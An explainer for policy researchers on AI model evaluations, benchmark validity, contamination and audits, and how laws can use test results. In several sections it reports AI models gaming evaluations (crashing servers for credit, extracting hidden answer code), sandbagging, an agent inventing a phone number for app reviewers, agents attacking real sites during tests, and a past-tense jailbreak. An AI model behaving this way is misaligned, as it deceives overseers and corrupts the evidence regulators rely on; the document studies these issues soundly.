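# What policy researchers need to know about AI evaluations before writing laws that depend on them

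## What is a model evaluation, and what do laws use it for?

An AI model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what others can stop it from doing. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do independent evaluators, who are private, academic or government testers outside the developer.

These models need testing because of how they are made. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read. A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge quantities of text and other data by adjusting billions of internal numbers. Nobody can yet read those numbers and say with confidence whether the model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus or break into a bank, so people test the model to find out.

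In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. But evaluation methods are still unsettled. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on one common type of test. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

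### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into company networks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that draws on the work of nine countries and the European Union, describes the steps in order. The institute first writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, such as the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer network without human help. It then picks tasks, perhaps 40 practice networks that each hide a secret string of characters only a successful intruder can read. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is a *benchmark*, which testers use to compare models.

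The model receives each task as a *prompt*, a written instruction. A language model on its own only produces text, so it also needs a *harness* (some authors write "scaffold"), software that runs the model's commands on the practice network, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. The harness also gives the model tools and memory. All this should happen on a sealed-off computer.

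Before the real run, the testers try to bring out the model's full ability by adjusting its prompts, tools and computing time, or by training it further. This is called *elicitation*. A model can act differently when given the same prompt again, so during the run the testers have it attempt each task several times. Each attempt produces a *transcript*, a log of what the model read, wrote and did.

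Scoring turns the transcripts into numbers. In this example, a program checks whether the model reported the right secret string. When many answers could be right, as with a plan for a laboratory experiment, testers write a marking scheme and often use a second language model to do the marking. The International Network wants testers to check that model's marks against human marks on a sample.

Finally, someone has to combine the results of the attempts into one score, and the score can depend heavily on the method. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of the 40 networks and succeeds in three of the ten on every network. Its score is 30% if the institute averages over all 400 attempts, 100% if it counts a network as breached when any attempt succeeds, and 0% if it requires more than half of the attempts to succeed. All three scores accurately summarise the same transcripts. Which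 one is relevant depends on how the model would be used. A criminal who can keep trying has reason to care about the 100%, and a company considering using the model to test its own defences would look at the 30%.

The chosen figure goes into a report or, if the developer ran the test, into its *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. The figure measures *demonstrated ability*, which is what the model did in this test under these conditions. Legislators have evidence of demonstrated ability, but they usually worry about *latent ability*, which is what the model could do under better elicitation, whether or not any test has shown it.

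### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The break-in test is a *capability evaluation*. A *propensity evaluation* of the same model would test whether it breaks into a neighbouring machine while doing an ordinary job, such as speeding up a slow server. A *safeguard evaluation* would measure how often the finished product's refusals and filters block requests for help with a break-in, disguised in many ways.

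Proof that a model can do something is weak evidence of its propensity, meaning when, if ever, it will try, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. This year, AI agents (models that act through tools with little supervision) attacked real business and government websites while testers were measuring how well they could hack, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The testers meant to measure capability, but the attacks also gave them some evidence about propensity.

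Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret. If testers leave them on, a low score may only mean that the model refused. That is useful to know about the product on sale, but much less useful for a copy whose safeguards someone has removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with input from over 100 experts, notes that safeguards are easier to remove when the developer lets the public download the model's internal numbers. Refusal counts are a rough measure even of the product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued that they may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

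NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* uses "evaluation" more loosely, to include assessments of a company's safety procedures as well as tests of what models can do and searches for bad behaviour. If a statute requires only "an evaluation", a developer could comply by doing any of these.

### The main forms of test

Question sets are the simplest form of evaluation. The model answers multiple-choice or written-answer questions, on virology for instance, and a program or a second model marks the answers. Testers can run these sets quickly on many models. Bengio and colleagues warn that question sets mostly show what a model knows, and that multiple-choice questions in particular leave room for shortcuts that inflate the score.

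In agent tasks, the model has to take actions, as in the break-in example. Testers sometimes summarize the results as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The harness matters a good deal here because a model with poor tools may fail at a task it could otherwise finish.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and look for a model's weaknesses, changing their approach as they learn how it responds. They can find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. Their findings also depend on who they are, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds they get. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low.

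An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The comparison group might have only internet search. This is the closest match of the four for a law concerned with what a novice could do with a model's help, but it needs human volunteers and time. When the task is building a weapon, no one can responsibly run the whole experiment, so researchers have to study safer parts of the task.

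### From transcript to legal consequence

A law might forbid the release of any model that can seriously help with an attack on a power grid. Applying that law to a report that a model scored 30% on the break-in test requires four inferences: from the transcripts to the score, from the score to the model's ability, from that ability to a real-world risk, and from the risk to the legal consequence.

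A score misrepresents the transcript when the scoring rule credits a success that the model did not earn or misses one that it did. Anthropic corrected such an error in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, after an improved check of one web-research benchmark flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran the 11 problems. The model still answered eight correctly, and its score on the benchmark fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The change was tiny, but readers could not have known that from the original score.

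A score misrepresents a model's ability when something other than that ability affects it. The training data, or a web page the model can look up during the test, may contain the questions or answers (*contamination*). Changes in wording or format may shift the score even though the task is the same (*prompt sensitivity*). *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points in measured safety between formats. Testers may put too little effort into drawing out the model's abilities, so that it looks weaker than it is (*under-elicitation*). The model may detect that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). It may also deliberately underperform, or its developer may make it do so (*sandbagging*). Finally, the test may lack *construct validity*, meaning that its tasks don't measure the ability they are said to measure.

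Outsiders often learn of such problems only if the developer discloses them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of a benchmark called ARC-AGI-1. A correction then disclosed that Anthropic had also trained it on the public test puzzles, which nobody could have worked out from the original chart of the model's scores on them. Anthropic replaced that chart with one showing scores on a semi-private set, which it said it had not trained on.

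An ability shown in a test may not match the real risk, because the world contains obstacles and opportunities that the test left out. The practice network has no security staff watching it, and a real attacker may have accomplices. A result's *external validity* is the degree to which it holds outside the test. Developers' own reports often give little detail on this. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. That is one critic's reading, but readers can easily check it against any system card by looking for a sentence that says what score would have counted as dangerous, and why.

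The last inference, from risk to consequence, fails when the law sets the wrong *capability threshold*, the stated level of ability at which a duty or restriction begins. Because tests can understate ability, a drafter may want a *safety margin*, a gap between the test result that triggers action and the higher level thought dangerous.

These weaknesses matter more for a *rule-out claim*, the claim that a model lacks a given dangerous ability, than for a claim that it has one. A sound transcript of a successful break-in proves that the model managed it at least once. A rule-out claim needs much more evidence, because a weak prompt or a clumsy harness can make a capable model fail.

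### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. They give three causes. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure. Second, good benchmark results do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, no tester can foresee every use. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

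Tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than test tasks, but they can also miss dangerous abilities before release. Legislators therefore cannot correct for these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

The report covers research published before December 2025, but the evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 seemed to think the problem remained. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said it was very difficult to make sure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that there are more sources of variation as tests expand from a model to a system to several agents together.

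These doubts carry some weight because they come from people who work on evaluation, and who still see value in it. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce called evaluation results among the industry's best forms of evidence about safety. Mallen thought there was now "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems game their tasks, they are not doing so for some very long-term goal. Evaluations can support a specific finding like that, but it is a mistake to treat such a finding as a general certification of safety.

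### Four legal uses of a result

A law can use an evaluation to decide who is covered. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and benchmarks can help establish whether a model has them. Legislators often use the computing power used in training as a stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not capture. A capability test would avoid that problem, but only if every developer runs it under comparable conditions.

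A result can also determine whether a model may be released. Signatories to the EU Code (the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025) commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its assessed risks acceptable. This use relies most heavily on the test, because permission to release usually depends on a claim that some risk or capability has been ruled out.

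Evaluations don't need to be as scientifically reliable when laws use them to inform regulators or the public. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. An imperfect result can still be informative if the developer explains how it got the result. Developers often don't explain this, and NPR found that their system cards can give little detail about how they reached their results.

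The last use of evaluations is as evidence after harm has occurred. In a negligence suit, for example, an injured party could use the developer's own test results to show that the developer knew what its model could do. A court would want to know exactly which model the developer tested, with what settings, and what the model did. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version and all relevant settings, because the logs may make no sense later without those details.

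## Does a benchmark measure the ability a law names?

The EU Code lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the features of a model that can create serious risk. Whether a test measures such a capability is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest.

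The phrase a law uses for an ability can cover very different skills. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines one cyber ability as being able to identify vulnerabilities, generate exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) or assist in cyberattacks. A model that can break into a bank overnight without help fits that description, but so, arguably, does one that explains a well-known software flaw to a beginner. A good test of whether a model can explain flaws may reveal very little about whether it can carry out a break-in.

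### Three tests of one phrase

A question set might test whether a model can identify the kind of flaw that lets an attacker read a website's database. A model that answers well could give a beginner useful facts about computer security, but so could a textbook. A correct answer doesn't show that the model can find such a flaw in an unfamiliar program.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a format testers borrowed from human hacking contests, the model has to find a planted weakness in a program or website and use it to read a "flag", a secret string like those in the break-in example. This measures whether the model can find and exploit a weakness, but under easier conditions than real attackers face, because they have no guarantee that a weakness exists or that there is anything worth looking for.

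A simulated network attack tests a model on several linked machines. The model might have to break into one, find a password there, and use it to reach another that holds the target data. Success takes planning and recovery from mistakes as well as technical skill, so this test comes closest to what most legislators probably have in mind. But many real attacks begin with someone tricking an employee, and a simulation without employees cannot measure whether a model could do that.

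Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things like personality tests, and they have names for these different shortcomings, several of which Bean and colleagues list. A test has *content validity* if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability, and none of the three tests above does this for the whole phrase. *Ecological validity* is how relevant the test is to real settings. *Convergent validity* concerns whether results agree with other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* concerns whether they agree less with tests of different abilities. For instance, if capture-the-flag scores followed general programming scores, a regulator could learn almost as much about hacking from a programming test.

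### What popular question sets cover

A developer that has to show compliance will be tempted to cite tests it already runs. Prandi and colleagues checked how far six well-known benchmarks would help it do so. They chose five that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report in their public documentation and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts then labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that the EU Code lists. The researchers compared three language models against these labels and used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full collection. A question could receive several labels.

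| What the question tests, in the EU Code's categories | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
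| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The six sets vary greatly in size, so Prandi and colleagues also averaged the shares across sets. On average, hallucination accounted for 61.6% of a set's relevant questions and unreliability for 31.2%.

Even the large numbers overstate how much the benchmarks test each risk. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the study counts any factual question because a wrong answer would be a falsehood. For broader risks, the study reports that the six sets have 88.2% coverage of "harmful manipulation", but that figure includes questions about hallucination and bias, which it treats as parts of that risk. Only 642 questions test manipulation itself. Of the 844 questions counted towards "loss of control", 813 concern a model's alignment with human values, and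 most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

The three zeros are convincing as a finding about these six benchmarks, since no plausible amount of mislabelling could hide serious coverage. They are also unsurprising, because a model evades oversight while carrying out a task, and it is hard to see how a written exam could test that. The zeros are much weaker evidence about testing as a whole. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although their own survey found both OpenAI and Anthropic using them. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests from outside groups such as METR and Apollo. Private and agent-based tests may therefore fill some of the gaps. Prandi and colleagues reply that such tests are not part of any standard public accountability, and they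 have a point, because a regulator cannot give credit for a test it has never seen. But a law that told developers to "use recognised benchmarks" would make the problem worse, because developers could comply by running only these six.

### When the label is wrong

Even when a benchmark exists for the ability a law names, the benchmark's name may be misleading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

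Correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label (bias, refusal, or detection of unsafe content) were often close to zero or negative, so a developer could look good or bad on "bias" depending on which bias test it chose. Among capability benchmarks, tests of "reasoning" agreed with tests of "knowledge" about as well as with other reasoning tests, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. A shared scoring format was a better predictor of agreement between two benchmarks' rankings than a shared label.

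BBQ is a bias test whose usual score, accuracy, may reflect reasoning ability instead. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't settle it. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. BBQ also supplies 96.4% of the bias questions that Prandi and colleagues counted, so one of the best-covered categories in their table depends almost entirely on this test.

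Two bias tests can agree only weakly and still both be good, because "bias" may cover several different things and each test could measure one of them well. The researchers also assigned the group labels themselves, often from vague descriptions. Still, a statute that says "bias" without saying which kind has the same ambiguity. A carefully designed benchmark can avoid it. Over-refusal benchmarks, built to catch models that turn down harmless requests, do measure something distinct, because models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on them. A law that rewarded refusal alone would favour the models most likely to turn away legitimate users.

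### How often benchmark makers check

Benchmark makers often don't settle these questions before publishing. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

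A benchmark can do well on most of these counts and still mislead readers who take its result as evidence of a broader ability. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a test of that subject, but they are more cautious about citing it as a test of logical reasoning. They also point out that an exam written for students without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good score on it would not predict how a model handles awkward ones.

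The review covers peer-reviewed academic work. It omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it could not have covered the private tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. Those might be better or worse than the benchmarks it reviewed. In most cases only one expert examined each article in depth, and where two did, their agreement was moderate, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

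Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reached a similar view in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). They reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial incentives and weak construct validity. In one example, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

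Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. Speaking for themselves and not for the European Commission, they conclude that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of providing the assurances policymakers want, and they call for standard ways to assess whether a benchmark is trustworthy. This matters for the EU AI Act, which relies on benchmarks to classify general-purpose models and to judge the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

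### What a score assumes

Suppose a test has 20 easy break-in tasks and 20 hard ones. Model A solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, while Model B solves ten of each. Both score 50%, so the score doesn't show that only Model B solved any of the hard tasks.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that we cannot tell from a score whether a benchmark measures the ability in question until the tester states a *theory of capability*, an account of what the capability is and how it produces right and wrong answers. In their view, a score never measures capability directly. People infer capability from the score, and that inference depends on some theory, even if no one has written it down.

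Most AI evaluations rely on the simplest one, classical test theory:

observed score = true score + random error

Every task counts equally, the tester takes the average, and A and B tie. Item response theory instead gives each model a hidden ability θ and sets its chance of solving a task at

P(success) = σ(aθ − b)

where b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the hard tasks in the example separate models more sharply than the easy ones, B comes out ahead of A. A further family, cognitive diagnostic models, replaces the single ability with a list of skills. The tester then has to decide whether a task requires all the relevant skills or whether any one of them will do.

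That last choice matters for anyone drafting a law about misuse. A break-in may require finding a weakness, writing an exploit and moving between machines. A model that lacks only the third skill could fail every simulated network attack, yet be very useful to a criminal who has that skill. Those failures are reassuring if the law is about what a model can do alone, but nearly irrelevant if it is about helping a person.

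Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven openly available models on eight language tasks to show that the choice of theory affects results. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but received a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. Estimates of "social reasoning" rose markedly under a theory that also included world knowledge as a skill, because under that theory some wrong answers could reflect missing knowledge instead.

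A score can be informative without a formal theory. A model that scores 30% on a break-in test has demonstrated some ability at the tasks in that test. Jo and Wilson's argument applies to the further inference that the model has, or lacks, "offensive cyber capabilities". They don't claim that any one theory is best. They want testers to publish an "Evaluation Card" that explains what a higher score is supposed to mean, what skills the tasks share, which conditions the testers held fixed, and whether the conclusion would hold under a different theory. A regulator could ask for the same four things.

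### Errors in both directions

Benchmarks can also misstate ability because of the features that make them convenient. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains why they can either overstate or understate it.

Benchmarks can overestimate ability because any task defined precisely enough to score automatically can also be trained for. Developers' training exercises increasingly resemble benchmarks, so a model may do well on the test without being able to do similar work elsewhere. Contamination, where test material appears in the training data, can also inflate scores. Scores can also be too high because test tasks are neater than real work and rarely come with its unclear instructions.

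Benchmarks can underestimate ability because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to that ability, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or a limit on how often it may use a website. A human helper could clear the obstacle in a minute, but nobody can do that across hundreds of automated runs. Some tasks are also far too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. One experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude built a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), cost about $20,000. Benchmarks usually report a model's average performance, which is lower than its best.

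Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding *open-world evaluations*. In these, an agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks, people may step in to remove incidental obstacles, and experts read the logs. In their first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The logs also showed that it had given Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number, which a pass-or-fail score would have missed. The run cost about $1,000. Developing the app accounted for only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

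A result like this is good evidence that something is possible and can give a legislature early warning, but it is poor evidence of how reliably a model can do it. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such trials are hard to reproduce and cannot cleanly rank models, and that human help makes it unclear how much of a success is due to the model. A law that required every developer to run the same open-world trial would therefore produce results that could not be fairly compared.

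### Ranking models with imperfect tests

Many people who use benchmarks would accept most of this and keep using them, because they need a quick, cheap way to tell which models are better. For that, a benchmark only has to put models in roughly the right order. Jo and Wilson grant that such uses are legitimate, and their own experiment lends this view some support, since averaging and item response theory generally ranked the seven models alike. Desai and colleagues' results for capability tests also lend it some support. If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge order models in much the same way, a regulator who wants to know which models are strongest overall may not need to worry much about which test to use.

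There is less direct evidence that rankings stay the same when someone else runs the test. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, a large earlier benchmarking project, and found an average correlation of 0.74 on ten benchmarks. The average was 0.25 on four others, where differences in answer format affected the scores. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so both figures are weak evidence.

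Rankings are enough for some legal purposes. A regulator with a small staff could use them to choose which new models to examine closely, where a mistake would waste some effort or delay the examination of a model. They work less well for safety properties, where tests with the same label often rank models differently. They cannot show that a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold. The ranking on a hacking benchmark could look the same whether the top model was harmless or the top ten were all dangerous.

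## Has the model seen the answers, and is the test itself sound?

A benchmark can test exactly the ability a law names and still produce a wrong score if the model has seen the answers or the test is faulty.

Suppose a model would get 50% of a test's questions right on its own ability. If 30% of the questions have leaked, and the model answers 95% of those correctly, its score is

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 50% = 63.5%

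A rival that has seen none of the answers and scores 60% would rank below the model that has seen some. Leaks raise weak models' scores most. The same leak would raise a model whose true rate is 10% by 25.5 points, to 35.5%, and one whose true rate is 90% by 1.5 points, to 91.5%.

Whether this inflation is dangerous depends on what the law uses the test to measure. It produces a false alarm on a test of hacking ability, which burdens the developer but does not hide a threat. If the test measures a medical product's accuracy, inflation makes an inaccurate product look accurate.

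### How answers reach a model

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks, so a model may have seen the test questions and answers before it is tested. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much this can raise a small open model's scores. The model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks when its training data included three copies of each, and 42.5% when it was trained on a similar amount of data without them.

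*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies of test questions can leave paraphrases, partial solutions, forum discussions and machine-written exercises based on the questions in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for such near-copies. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces.

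The researchers then trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were near-copies of questions from one half of a reasoning benchmark. These models beat models trained on clean data by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which they had not seen. In a separate experiment, training on near-copies of MBPP problems also raised Olmo's score on a different programming benchmark, so some of what it learned may have been real skill. Nobody knows whether the effect is as large in the biggest commercial models.

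A benchmark can also be contaminated without any of its questions leaking. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. A model trained on those reports may recall the answer without working it out. Likewise, a forecasting question tests only memory if the event happened before the model's training data ends.

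Finally, a model with web access can look up the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave medical exam questions to AI agents that search the web. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. When a second agent, Tongyi, found such a page, it scored over 95% on three older question sets but 73% on a harder set. It found such pages for only 22 questions in the harder set. Wang and colleagues estimate that lookups raised overall scores by at most 4%, partly because the agent could often have answered correctly anyway.

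### What each detector misses

The usual check looks for sequences of words that appear in both a test question and the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a scan of one open model family's training data for eight-word sequences found matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. It acknowledges that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, on the near-copies they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Outsiders usually cannot run these checks because most leading developers keep their training data secret.

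Benchmark makers can add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can then filter any document that contains it out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. But someone who copies a question into a forum probably won't copy the string with it, and the string won't keep the benchmark out of the training data if a developer ignores it.

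Outsiders who lack the training data can still look for signs that a model has memorized test questions, such as unusual confidence in a question's exact wording. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that these signs are noisy for a single question, so researchers pool them over many questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can change the result. A negative result does not prove that the model never saw the test.

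Another approach is to write a new test with questions of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the model's score falls. A large fall suggests that the model had memorised the old questions. If the score doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks, because Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved on unseen questions too. Testers can also change the names and numbers in existing questions. Angulo and colleagues want them to choose the changes before scoring and publish the results for both versions. They treat a gap larger than chance would explain as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

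Questions written after a model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data. But they may still follow a familiar template, and a model with web access can look up the answers once someone posts them. Outsiders also generally have to trust the developer about the cutoff date.

The transcript is the best evidence of whether a model looked up answers during the test. However, Wang and colleagues' automated detector missed about one in six of the leaked answers that human reviewers found in transcripts from one question set.

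### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model could do a programmer's job. Its tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had experts screen 1,699 problems from an earlier version of the test, with three experts on each, and kept 500.

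By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

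In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the description asked for. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, though it is easy to misquote as a figure for the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited problems that were difficult for its model, which are more likely to be faulty. It found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the whole set is invalid, so experts evidently differ on how bad a problem must be before it counts as invalid.

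OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce specific details of some problems or their fixes, and Gemini needed only a task's identifier. This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not estimate how much the exposure had raised any model's score.

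OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

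Some of the tests in SWE-bench Pro were too lax, so incomplete fixes could pass. A model that failed every broken task could score at most 73% if the lower count of broken tasks is right, or 66% if the higher one is. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks, whether through lax tests, good guesses or leaked answers.

A test that rejects correct work makes a model look weaker than it is. For a law about dangerous abilities, understating a model's ability is more worrying than overstating it, because a low score could help a developer argue that its model falls below a threshold.

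### Errors in FrontierMath

Private test questions can still contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it reported errors in 42%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

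The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a brief account of Epoch's announcements. So the errors did little harm to comparisons between models, but they would have made any pass mark unreliable.

### When the model cheats

A model can also pass by cheating, or exploiting a gap between what the test should measure and how the testers built it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes cases from the records of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some models searched the web for walkthroughs of hacking exercises. Others were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server but crashed it instead, and the automated marking gave them credit. Crashing servers accounted for at least 4.8% of attempts on one cyber benchmark, while the rates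 on two other benchmarks were below 1%.

Those figures are minimums, and other testers have found more. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in its cyber tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

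Cheating can make a result almost uninterpretable. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. On one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

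| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

There is no obviously right way to score an attempt in which the model cheated. The model might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A criminal would not care whether a model followed the rules, but could not use a bug in METR's software to attack a bank.

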